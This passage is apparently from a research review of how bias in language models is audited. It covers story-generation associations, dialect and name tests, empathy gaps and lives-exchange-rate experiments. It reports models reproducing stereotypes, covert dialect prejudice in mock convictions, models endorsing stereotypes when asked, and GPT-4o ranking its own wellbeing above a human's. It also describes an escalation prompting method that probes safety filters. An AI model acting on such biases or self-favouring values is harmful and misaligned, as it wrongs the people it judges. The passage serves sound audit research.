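The choice of score matters just as much. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), an early audit of stories, describes a character named Priya, a new employee from India who has to adjust to American work culture and is grateful. A toxicity score would not flag this description because calling someone grateful is a compliment. The stereotype of the obedient Asian woman becomes clear only when looking across the portrayals of Priya, none of which give her leadership qualities.

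### Recognising a stereotype and writing one

Older tests mostly measure whether a model can recognise a stereotype. In the best known, BBQ, the model reads about a short scene with people from two groups and answers a question such as which of them did something wrong. If the scene doesn't give enough information, the correct answer is that it can't be determined. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) cites a BBQ score of 99.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. A test on which leading models make almost no mistakes can't be used to rank them or to show whether the next one is better.

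The format is also a strong hint that the model is being tested for bias, since it pairs two named groups with a suspicious question. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) had 12 models judge scenarios from BBQ. Their judgements matched human values better when the question was negative or the answer stated the harmful stereotype. They matched worst when neither was the case, possibly because safety training had made the models sensitive to negative wording in particular.

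A request for a story contains no such hint. If the user says only that the protagonist is poor, the model has to invent a job, a religion and a home, and each choice is defensible.

### Associations across 650,000 stories

Le Jeune and colleagues asked language models for stories of about 200 words. Each prompt specified one fact about the protagonist, such as a low income, and one situation, such as a job interview. Pairing 79 facts, which covered 19 attributes, with 36 situations gave 2,844 stories per model in each language. Twenty-three models from ten companies wrote about 650,000 stories in total, in English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand.

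Three language models then read each story and recorded the protagonist's other attributes, or "unknown" where the story gave no evidence. The team tested whether each attribute depended on the one fixed in the prompt, and then which particular values were responsible. It kept a pair of values if the link was statistically significant, after correcting for the large number of tests, and had a lift of at least 2. The lift of b given a is

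Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

If 5% of a model's protagonists can't read but 20% of its farm workers can't, the lift is 4.

This produced 1,580 associations, many of them harmless, such as farmers living in the country. The team left it to 247 people in the UK to decide which were harmful. About eight people rated each association from 1 to 5 on whether it reinforces a harmful stereotype, and it counted as harmful if the median was at least 4. The study's project website, where Le Jeune and colleagues list the results, includes these:

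| Fixed in the prompt | Over-represented in the stories | Models, of 23 | Lift | Harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Non-binary | Works in the arts | 23 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Unemployed | Homeless | 15 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Low income | Immigrant | 6 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Works in agriculture | Illiterate | 5 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

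Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and about 200 harmless ones. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half the models, which suggests a common source, probably overlapping training data. Larger models did not produce fewer harmful associations, and models that rank higher in public head-to-head comparisons produced, if anything, slightly more.

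The method itself can produce small differences between models. The link between rural and retired protagonists counts as harmful even though raters gave it an average of only 2.9, just below the midpoint. This can happen when five of eight raters agree mildly and three disagree strongly. Lift also cannot exceed 1/P(b). GPT-5.4 made about 60% of its protagonists women, so if that share holds in the stories compared, no association with "woman" can have a lift above 1.67, which is too low for the method to flag.

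Lift also compares a model's stories with one another, not with census data. Poor people do have less schooling on average, and the audit doesn't test whether the models exaggerate this. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that a true pattern can still do harm when millions of stories repeat it. That is reasonable, but it makes the result evidence of stereotyping rather than evidence that a model rates poor people as worth less.

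### The same model in another language

About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Models linked being rural with being illiterate almost only in languages that the stories tied to developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations, and since Dutch belongs to a different language family from the other two, shared culture is a likelier explanation than shared grammar or vocabulary. A few associations appeared in all ten languages, including one between women and office support jobs.

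Harmful associations also shifted between groups, generally becoming more common for protected minorities among a language's speakers and less common for the majority. Christians were an exception, with more harmful associations in the seven languages whose speakers are mostly Christian. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that "Christian" in an English prompt tends to lead models to write about a working-class Latin American immigrant, along with the stereotypes about that group. Their method can't confirm this because it examines only two attributes at a time.

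An audit in English alone would miss much of this. The British raters, about 90% of whom were white, may also have missed much of it. They may not recognise stereotypes familiar only to Hindi or Arabic speakers, so the counts for those languages are probably too low.

### Writing what they rate as harmful

The team also gave the 23 models the raters' task. The models' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with people's, where 1 would mean that both ranked the associations in the same order. Models and people agreed on whether an association was harmful in 77% of cases. Every model had produced associations that it then rated as harmful.

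The two tasks differ in a way that could explain this apparent hypocrisy. The rating question describes a pattern across stories, for instance that poor protagonists have a basic education more often than others do. A model writing a story has no access to the thousands of others it has written, and one poor man who left school early is not a stereotype. Even a model that checked each of its stories perfectly could therefore still produce the whole pattern.

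A second weakness of self-checking is that models rated stereotypes about income, education and employment as less harmful than people did. These attributes account for many of the harmful associations in the models' stories. The models rated gender stereotypes, which safety research has studied for longer, as slightly more harmful than people did.

Prompt instructions that forbade stereotypical depictions tended to reduce harmful associations, but instructions that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters did not.

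### A stereotype made of compliments

Gutman and Gilead (2026), in *From Myth to Model*, used a different method and found a larger stereotype of Jewish people that includes the link to finance. They had GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, generate 252 names of Jewish and non-Jewish Americans aged 18 to 80 and write a life story of about 100 words for each. They then removed the names and all references to religion and had the characters' traits rated. According to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*, the raters were GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek and 378 people.

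In Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026), characters who had started out with Jewish names came across as more competent, privileged, dominant, self-controlled and obsessive, and as less likable. The stereotype content model links this combination of high competence and low warmth to envy. In one example, which compares two 52-year-old men, Zachary Oppenheimer became an ambitious financial analyst who struggles with the personal toll of success, while Curtis Stewart became a stubborn but supportive man who makes history vivid.

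The human ratings are the best evidence here. People who never saw the names found the same differences, so the differences are in the stories and not just in how a model scores them. The last steps are weaker evidence. Gutman and Gilead asked models which fictional characters fitted the traits, and got answers such as Walter White and Michael Corleone. They then told the models that the study was about prejudice and asked which social groups the traits suggested. All three models named Jews, which shows that they can identify the stereotype, but a question that mentions prejudice makes that answer likely. Berman Archive's *Documensch Summer Research* likewise notes that models flag the stereotype as antisemitic when asked directly. StereoTales found the same gap between what models write and what they recognise.

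The story prompt was also leading, because it told the model to treat a name as a clue to character. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* reports that the prompt cast the model as a novelist adept at matching names to character traits. The study therefore shows that the model has these associations, but not how strongly they would affect a story without that instruction. Comparison names such as Tyler Johnson and Dylan Wilson may suggest a different class or region as well as a different religion.

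### Prompts that ask for hostility

In some audits, researchers ask models directly for hostile text. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) introduced a method that starts with a sentence saying that a group are, or are not, nice people. The researchers ask a model to make the sentence more toxic, then feed the answer back with the same request until a safety filter blocks it or the model repeats itself. They did this for 1,266 nationalities, religions and ethnic groups.

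*Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (Magu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 190,599 of the resulting texts, all from Mistral 7B, a small model. No chain started with people with mental illness, but many reached them, and some of the texts called for their confinement or death. The team built a network of the attacked groups, with a link from one group to another when the second appeared in the next text of a chain. Links that occurred more often had more weight. Mental-health groups had on average 2.6 times the link weight of other groups, and chains could reach them in fewer steps.

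Every prompt demanded hostility, so the hostility is weak evidence of the model's values. The choice of targets is stronger evidence, because no prompt named these groups. Mental-health groups make up 0.8% of the network's 24,184 points and carry about 2% of the link weight. But "other groups" is a weak comparison. The team merged duplicates only among the 2,500 most frequent names, so many of the remaining points are probably rare phrases. A comparison with other groups that people often insult would be more informative.

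Magu and colleagues also found that stigma increased along the chains. The share of targets that a text presented as losing status or facing discrimination was 70 percentage points higher when a mental-health group first appeared than at the start of the same chain. However, the method prompts the model for more toxic text at each step, so later texts should be harsher whoever the target is. Separating the effect of the target from the effect of the escalating prompts would require a comparison with other groups that first appear at the same step. The results may not carry over to other models, since the original study found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the method.

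In *Auditing LLM Responses to Harmful Stereotypes Targeting Mental Health Groups*, Dutta, Magu and colleagues (2026) asked a range of open-weight models to justify stereotypes about people with mental illness and to justify restricting their rights. Several widely used models endorsed the stereotypes, at rates that varied with the model family, the version and the condition. Common moderation tools often missed these answers. That failure matters regardless of why the model complied, because the text still argues for discrimination.

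### Separating compliance from value

A model that justifies a stereotype on request may justify whatever a user asks it to. Auditors can test this by asking it to argue the opposite or by making the same request about other groups. If a model argues for barring people with schizophrenia from a job but declines to do so for people with depression, a general tendency to comply can't explain the difference. The variation between conditions that Dutta and colleagues report is therefore better evidence of a harmful value than the models' compliance.

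Even a difference between groups can come from uneven safety training. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refuse to write toxic text about some groups but comply when the target is a more dominant group. Counting only toxic answers might therefore make the model look most hostile to the dominant group.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) counts refusals, answers with a warning and direct answers separately. Its stereotype score is the number of stereotypical choices divided by the number of prompts answered, so readers need the refusal rate to interpret it. A model that refuses 90 of 100 prompts and picks the stereotype in nine of the other ten scores 0.9, although it produced a stereotype on only nine of the 100 prompts. On tasks that forced a choice between two people with stated identities, most of the seven models complied, and the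 score was 0.987.

Refusals can also depend on formatting. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024) found that removing the markers that identify a prompt as part of a chat sharply increased toxic stereotyping.

Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, largely avoided the problem by asking about human rights, where the right answer is the same for everyone. They gave seven models 4,738 prompts about 205 national and stateless ethnic identities. Four of the models hedged or failed to affirm a group's rights significantly more often for some identities than for others, and the disparity persisted when the team reworded the prompts. The team hadn't requested hostile answers, so obedience to instructions is a poor explanation for the disparity.

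Another control is to compare a loaded prompt with a neutral one. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish texts from before 1918. One of them produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper when given a period phrase about "the Jewish question". A larger one wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group when given the opening of an ordinary news item. One sample of each can't establish a rate, but the contrast shows how much the opening words affect the output.

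### Depicting a prejudice without sharing it

Some prompts ask models to report other people's prejudice. In their survey of stereotypes about sexual and gender minorities, Ostrow and Lopez told models to rate groups "as viewed by society" and said they were not interested in the models' own beliefs, so a low rating may accurately describe public opinion. They also analysed generated text, in which bisexual and non-binary people received more negative descriptions, often focused on hardship. A story about a character who faces discrimination doesn't insult anyone, but a model that gives non-binary characters little else to do reduces them to their difficulties, and word scores can't distinguish the two cases.

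*Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* collected over 30,000 descriptions of 240 social groups and asked the language models whether they agreed with them. StereoTales found that models readily reject associations they go on producing, so these answers may not reflect what the models generate.

StereoTales is less exposed to this problem because it records facts about the protagonist, not what characters say, so a bigoted ferryman in the background doesn't affect the result. For the same reason, it counts a story that mocks a poor woman the same as one that respects her.

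### Averages and rare outputs

Most audits compare averages or counts, which can hide the worst outputs. Suppose a scorer rates 10,000 answers about each of two towns from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dehumanising). Every answer about the first town scores 0.10. For the second town, Harnwick, 9,950 answers score about 0.095, and the other 50 call its residents vermin and score 1. Both averages round to 0.10, so comparing them would miss those 50 answers. An audit can catch them by also reporting the share of answers that score above a high threshold.

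The main audits do little to measure severity. StereoTales doesn't score the severity of a story, and Magu and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't account for how intense an attack is. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias* records whether an answer is harmful, but not how harmful.

Small samples also limit what these audits can rule out. If none of n answers is dehumanising, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. StereoTales has 36 stories for each model, language and fixed fact. Even if none of the 36 were dehumanising, the true rate could be as high as about 8%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 stories for each group.

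## Disguised tests with dialects, names and assigned identities

Developers train their models to be careful when a prompt names a social group, so a disguised test leaves the name out. The researcher signals the group through the dialect a person writes in or through a first name, keeps everything else the same, and asks the model about that person. A related design assigns the model an identity and asks it to judge how strongly someone else feels.

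### One message in two dialects

In the matched-guise test, developed by sociolinguists, listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' traits. If the content is the same, a difference in the ratings reflects the listeners' attitudes to those languages or dialects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

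They compared African American English, which has its own grammar, with Standard American English. In African American English, for example, "She be working late" means that she regularly works late. They took 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard English, and put every tweet and translation into prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says t tends to be", where t is the text. They then measured the probability that the model assigned to each adjective on a list.

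For an adjective x, a prompt v and n pairs of texts, where a_i is the African American English version and s_i the standard one, the score is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ_i log [ P(x | v(a_i)) / P(x | v(s_i)) ]

Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after the dialect version of a tweet and 0.2% after the standard version. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. If the two probabilities are equal for a second tweet, the log ratio is 0, and the score, which is the average over both tweets, is about 0.35. A positive score means that the model links the adjective more strongly to African American English. Because the score uses ratios, a common word such as "nice" doesn't score higher just because it is common.

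Translation removes differences in meaning, but people who write in different dialects tend to write about different things. The team therefore ran a second version with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect and compared average probabilities across the two sets. The results were broadly the same.

### Praise for the group and contempt for its dialect

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies beginning in 1933 in which Americans picked the five words that best described an ethnic group. Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old.

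When the prompt mentioned Black people explicitly, GPT-4's five strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When only the dialect signalled the group, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated the dialect most strongly with "dirty". Most of these words are demeaning without denying anyone's humanity, but several imply a lack of refinement and self-control, which Haslam counts among the traits that separate people from animals.

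Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text showed that a general bias against dialects, or against text that seemed to contain mistakes, did not adequately explain the results. All eight features of African American English that the team examined separately, such as writing "-in" for "-ing", evoked the stereotypes, and texts with more of the features evoked them more strongly.

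Hofmann and colleagues also conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people, including those from 1933. This is their least secure finding, because the two measurements differ. The Princeton students described a named group, whereas the models' score identifies the words that most distinguish one dialect from another. A fairer comparison would show people the same tweets, without mentioning race, and ask them about the writers.

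### Jobs, convictions and sentences

The same score can rank occupations instead of adjectives. Across 84 occupations, the average was −0.046, so a typical job was roughly 4.5% less probable after a text in African American English. The jobs with the weakest links to the dialect, such as psychologist, professor and economist, required a degree. The jobs with the strongest links included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. The strength of the link accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, also gives results for individual models, and in GPT-3.5 this relation was too weak to rule out chance.

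In two mock trials, the only evidence was a tweet that had nothing to do with a crime.

| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence to death for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

Only the gaps in this table are meaningful. The team adjusted each verdict's probability for how likely the model was to give that verdict with no tweet in the prompt, so 68.7% doesn't estimate how often a model would convict a real defendant. The gap in convictions appeared in every model tested, and the gap in death sentences appeared in every model except T5, where a single version, T5 base, caused the exception. The experiment isolates the effect of dialect, since nothing else in the prompt could justify a different verdict. A real case file would contain other evidence that might outweigh the dialect.

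### What size and human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues found that overt stereotypes weakened as models grew, while covert prejudice against African American English became stronger, even though larger models were better at predicting text in that dialect. Judging by the sample counts, however, the largest size class contained only GPT-3.5, so the result for the largest models depends on a single model.

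To study human feedback, the team compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which had it. These were the five strongest associations:

| Cue | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Race named | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Dialect only | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

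On a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable), covert associations, those with the dialect, averaged −1.15 in GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. Chance could easily explain that difference, though the comparison used only a small set of prompts and could have missed a modest improvement. Overt associations, those with the group's name, rose significantly, to 1.05. Feedback alone may not explain this rise, because GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways, including more training on computer code.

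Hofmann and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People recognise open racism, so developers filter it out of the training data and raters mark it down. Few people notice prejudice against a dialect, and common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat two dialects equally. Another possible explanation is that alignment makes a model less likely to represent race at all, which researchers have examined in models' activations.

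### Retests on newer models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the same 2,019 pairs. They had each model rate every tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. Their main measure was Cohen's d, the average difference between the paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

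When given one tweet at a time, the models rated the standard version higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. Most effects were small to moderate. The effect for "articulate" was among the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69, while that for "determined" was below 0.2. The differences generally grew when the models were given both versions together. The average increase was 52% for DeepSeek-V3, but other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase. Employers and teachers often want a ranking, so a test that presents one text at a time may underestimate the bias in that use.

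The bias extends beyond American English. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, pairs of Wikipedia passages, one in standard German and the other in one of seven dialects, such as Bavarian or Low German. In one task, a model had to recommend which writer should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farm workers. A score of 1 meant the model always made the stereotypical choice, and 0 meant it showed no preference. On decisions about education, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, which amounts to making the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time.

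A forced choice can exaggerate a small preference. If a model consistently rates one writer very slightly less suited to psychiatry, it will assign that writer to the farm stall every time. The score therefore shows how consistent the preference is, but little about how strong it is. It is still good evidence that the dialect affects the decision. Bui and colleagues also replaced the dialect with standard German in which about half the words were randomly corrupted. The bias against dialect was stronger than the bias against corrupted text on every trait except friendliness. In all 22 comparisons where two models from the same family differed significantly in their decisions based on dialect text, the larger model was more biased, which agrees with Hofmann's finding on size.

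In both retests, naming the dialect often made the bias worse. It did so in 88% of the significant comparisons in the German study's decision task, and in the American study mainly when the two tweets appeared together. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues on another point, but all three results could be true, because Hofmann's team named a race and the later teams named a dialect. A rater who would object to calling Black people unintelligent may see nothing wrong with calling someone who writes in dialect less educated. If so, feedback from raters would improve what models write about a named race but not what they write about a named dialect.

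*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller study, with 15 pairs of sentences, but it includes a more recent Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked whether each writer was a software engineer or a janitor, the model chose janitor for 14 of the 15 sentences in African American English, but split almost evenly between the two jobs for the standard English versions. Two other models showed little or no difference on this question. Some of the pairs are poorly matched. In one, the standard English writer is "exhausted" while the other is "tired as hell", so swearing may account for part of the gap.

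*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested which dialect a model predicts will come next. Standard English was easier for all six models to predict, even after a passage in African American English. Such a preference could lead a model to rewrite a user's words unasked, but it involves no judgement of the user.

### Names and dialects compared

Social scientists increasingly use language models to annotate text by labelling thousands of passages for tone, opinion or the author's character. Any biased labels enter the data, and readers of the finished study cannot see them. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected over four million judgements.

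The first experiment used 211 short biographical texts and 200 first names typical of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arab people in the United States. Each model read pairs of texts that differed only in the name and answered 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was intelligent and whether the person was lazy. The gap is the share of "yes" answers for the minority name minus the share for the White name.

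Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with names associated with Black Americans as more aggressive. The average gap was only 0.012, or about 12 extra "yes" answers per thousand texts, and the gap was statistically significant in just one model. The agreement between models is unlikely to be pure noise, but their results aren't independent. All the models read the same texts with names from the same list, so a few unusual names could have influenced all of them in the same way. The evidence on self-discipline is stronger. Eighteen models rated people with Black names lower, by an average of 0.060, and the gap was significant in seven.

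The results for Asian names were more mixed. Most models rated people with these names as more intelligent but less warm, sociable and confident, which is close to the envied combination of high competence and low warmth. Denying people warmth is also part of mechanistic dehumanisation, but a gap of 0.025 is far too small to count as denial.

On one question, hireability, the bias went the other way, with all 19 models rating people with Black names above people with White names, by an average of 0.031. The gap for Arab names was 0.076. In experiments with real employers, applicants with minority names tend to get fewer replies. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected the form of bias that auditors check most often.

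The second experiment used 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each written in both standard and African American English. The gaps were much larger than in the first experiment, and almost all disfavoured African American English.

| Question | Average gap for the dialect | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 | 19 |
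| Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 | 19 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | 19 | 14 |
| Intelligent | −0.179 | 16 | 11 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.148 | 16 | 9 |
| Expresses anger | +0.153 | 19 | 9 |

Eighteen models also rated the dialect versions as more toxic, which agrees with earlier findings on dedicated toxicity filters. The gap on tone is the largest, but the gap on intelligence is more worrying. Professional writing in the United States conventionally uses standard English, so a model may answer "no" to the question about tone because it has learned that convention, however unfair it is. The convention can't justify a gap on intelligence, because the two versions express the same thoughts.

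The hireability results show most clearly that a model can pass a test with names and still be biased against a dialect. An auditor who changed only the names would conclude that these models slightly favour Black applicants, but one who changed the dialect would find a penalty about ten times as large. The two gaps don't measure the same thing, because a passage full of dialect features is a much stronger cue than one first name and also suggests class, region and informality.

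Tests on more recent models have the same limitation. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) found that changing names or stated ethnicity had no significant effect on the scores that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to CVs, though variation between runs could hide a small effect. They did not vary the dialect. The dialect tests described here include no models later than those from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They show that the bias persisted in models released well after those Hofmann tested, but not whether it persists in the strongest models of late 2026.

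### How strongly do other people feel?

Assuming that some people feel less than others is a mild form of denying that they have feelings. Psychologists have found that people tend to empathise less with outsiders than with members of their own group. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) tested whether language models reproduce this gap.

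The researchers gave a model an identity, for instance with the instruction "You are a white person", and showed it a real person's description of an event that had caused an emotion, such as sadness after a job rejection. The prompt also gave that person an identity. The model then predicted the strength of the emotion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used 6,050 events and varied both identities across race or ethnicity, nationality and religion.

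For each pair of identities, they averaged the predictions over all events and expressed the result in standard deviations from the overall mean. The empathy gap, δ, is then

δ = average for pairs from the same group − average for pairs from different groups

A positive δ means that the model predicts stronger emotion when both identities belong to the same group. Averaged over categories and prompts, δ was 2.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.20 for Qwen2 7B, 0.77 for Mistral 7B and 0.13 for Llama 3.1 70B, whose δ was sometimes negative. The larger Llama was less biased than the smaller one, which is the reverse of the trend for dialect. However, two models are too few to establish a trend.

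In the basic race and ethnicity test with Llama 3.1 8B, δ was 1.73 and one standard deviation was about 15 points, so the gap was about 27 points on the original 100-point scale. When the team retold the events in the third person, the gap shrank to about 13 points. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the wording, although its direction was stable for this model.

The link to dehumanisation is only partial, because a model that predicts a sadness of 45 for an outsider and 70 for an insider still predicts that the outsider is sad. Infra-humanisation, as Leyens and colleagues described it, concerns finer emotions in particular, such as guilt and pride. The events also covered basic emotions, such as fear and anger, and the gap score combines the two kinds. Testing for infra-humanisation would require checking whether the gap is wider for guilt than for fear.

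A simpler explanation for the gap is that the model was playing a part. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to follow its assigned identity more strictly generally widened the gap. The lowest prediction in the nationality test came when the model was assigned the identity of a person from Palestine and the other person was from Israel. A novelist asked to write such a character might make the same choice. Hou and colleagues say they do not believe models empathise with anyone, and they treat predicted intensity as a proxy. A difference that persists whatever identity the model is assigned is better evidence of the model's own pattern. Llama 3.1 8B seemed to make the lowest predictions for Asian people overall, which role-play doesn't easily explain.

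### Holding a judgement and predicting one

All these designs can show that a cue causes a change in the output. If two prompts differ only in dialect, and the answers differ by more than the variation between repeated runs, the dialect caused the difference. Records of real applicants cannot support as strong a conclusion, because applicants' dialects may correlate with their schools, jobs and opportunities.

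These tests can't show whether the model holds the judgement or predicts that other people would make it. Given the prompt "a person who says this tends to be", the model may continue as web text would, and much of the web is prejudiced against African American English. The verdicts in the mock trials could also be predictions of what other people would decide. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi as more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English. A model that accurately predicted the verdicts of such listeners would convict speakers of the dialect more often, as the tested models did.

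Some prompts make the second reading less natural. Törnberg, for example, asked whether a person was intelligent, without asking what others would think. But the model learned to answer such questions from text and ratings that people produced, so its answer may still reproduce their opinions. A better test would ask the model for both its own rating of a writer and its prediction of an average reader's rating. If both ratings varied with dialect to the same extent, the model would at least be failing to separate other people's prejudice from its own assessment.

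The reply is that a model does the same harm in use whether it holds a prejudice or only predicts one. An applicant whose writing is rated as unintelligent can lose the job either way, because the employer wanted an assessment of the applicant and will act on the score as if it were one. A harmful value, in the sense used here, also does not require the model to believe the prejudice. This reply is convincing for any system that scores, ranks or labels people. It is weaker when a user has openly asked for a prediction, as when a sociologist asks how employers will react to a dialect, because an answer that left out the prejudice would then be wrong.

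The distinction may still matter for correction, because a clearer instruction might be enough if a model is predicting other people's reactions only because the prompt is ambiguous. Ullasci and colleagues found that telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to check step by step whether its answer depended on grammar or dialect reduced the bias, but the instruction did not work equally well for every model. Kondapally and colleagues also reduced bias in most cases by asking for fair ratings, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run.

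## Forced choices between the lives of different groups

Tests with dialects and names measure a model's judgement of one person at a time. A more direct approach is to ask the model whose lives it would rather save, and to repeat the question with different groups and numbers. The answers are used to calculate an exchange rate, the number of lives in one group that the model treats as equal to one life in another. Whether the best-known result, ten Americans for one Japanese person, is evidence of a harmful value depends on how the rate was calculated and how the model interpreted the question.

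### From paired choices to an exchange rate

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) start with a list of outcomes, each stating how many people from one group are saved from dying of a terminal illness. They show the model two outcomes and ask which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually ask each question ten times, and they swap the order of the options because models often favour one letter. For each pair, they record how often the model chose each outcome, such as 70% for the first. A program then picks further pairs, mostly ones whose ranking is still unclear.

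Next, the researchers fit a random-utility model to these shares. A utility is a number for how strongly the language model prefers an outcome. Because the answers vary from run to run, each outcome x gets an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x². The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into about 84% and 2 into about 98%. Fitting means adjusting the averages and variances until the predictions match the observed shares as closely as possible.

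The last step relates utility to the number of lives. For each group, the team fits the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people saved. Since ln 1 = 0, b is the utility of saving one person, and a measures how fast utility grows as the number rises. The team leaves out groups that the curve fits badly. Two options are equally good when their utilities are equal. If groups 1 and 2 have the same a, this happens when

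N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

Suppose a is 1 for both groups. If b is 3.0 higher for group 2, the rate is e^3.0, or about 20 lives from group 1 for one from group 2. If b is 0.63 higher, the rate is about 1.9 to 1.

The rate depends on the slope a as well as the gap, so the same rate can come from a strong preference between groups, or from a weak preference in a model whose choices depend little on how many people are saved. Suppose every variance is 1. With a = 1 and a gap of 3.0, the rate is 20 to 1, and the model would choose group 2 about 98% of the time when the groups are the same size. With a = 0.2 and a gap of 0.6, the rate is still 20 to 1, but the model would choose group 2 only about 66% of the time.

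### The rankings

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, now an old model, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Of eleven countries, it valued lives in Nigeria most, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. It traded about 20 American lives for one Nigerian life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

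The team also compared the wellbeing of particular people and AI systems, measured in years of healthy life. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. But the prompt referred to GPT-4o only as "you". When a critic tried several descriptions on the smaller GPT-4o mini, it ranked healthy years for "you" far above the same years for "you" with a note that this meant an AI assistant. Some of the apparent selfishness may therefore arise because the model didn't take "you" to mean an AI. This objection doesn't apply to the result for other AI agents, though it is unclear what a year of healthy life would be for a program.

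In October 2025 a blogger applied a similar method to race, sex and immigration status in newer models, all since superseded. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, a white life was worth an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. GPT-5's answers valued white lives at a twentieth of the rest, with little difference among the other races. The models' answers favoured saving women over men, by about 3 to 2 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and by more than 4 to 1 in GPT-5 Mini. Only Grok 4 Fast's answers valued lives almost equally across both race and sex. The blogger suspected that its developer, xAI, had intended this, and urged the company to explain how it had done it.

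One result from the same tests suggests that the rates partly reflect the wording of the group labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigration category and "illegal aliens" second from bottom, though the two phrases describe much the same people. If the model were weighing only lives, it would rank them together. The tone of the labels seems to explain a good part of the gap, and may do the same for other groups.

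More recent models also rank groups consistently. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. These utilities predicted 93% of new choices about lives in different countries and 99% of those about religions. The percentages measure how consistent each ranking is, not how far apart the groups are.

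### Two pieces of news or one choice

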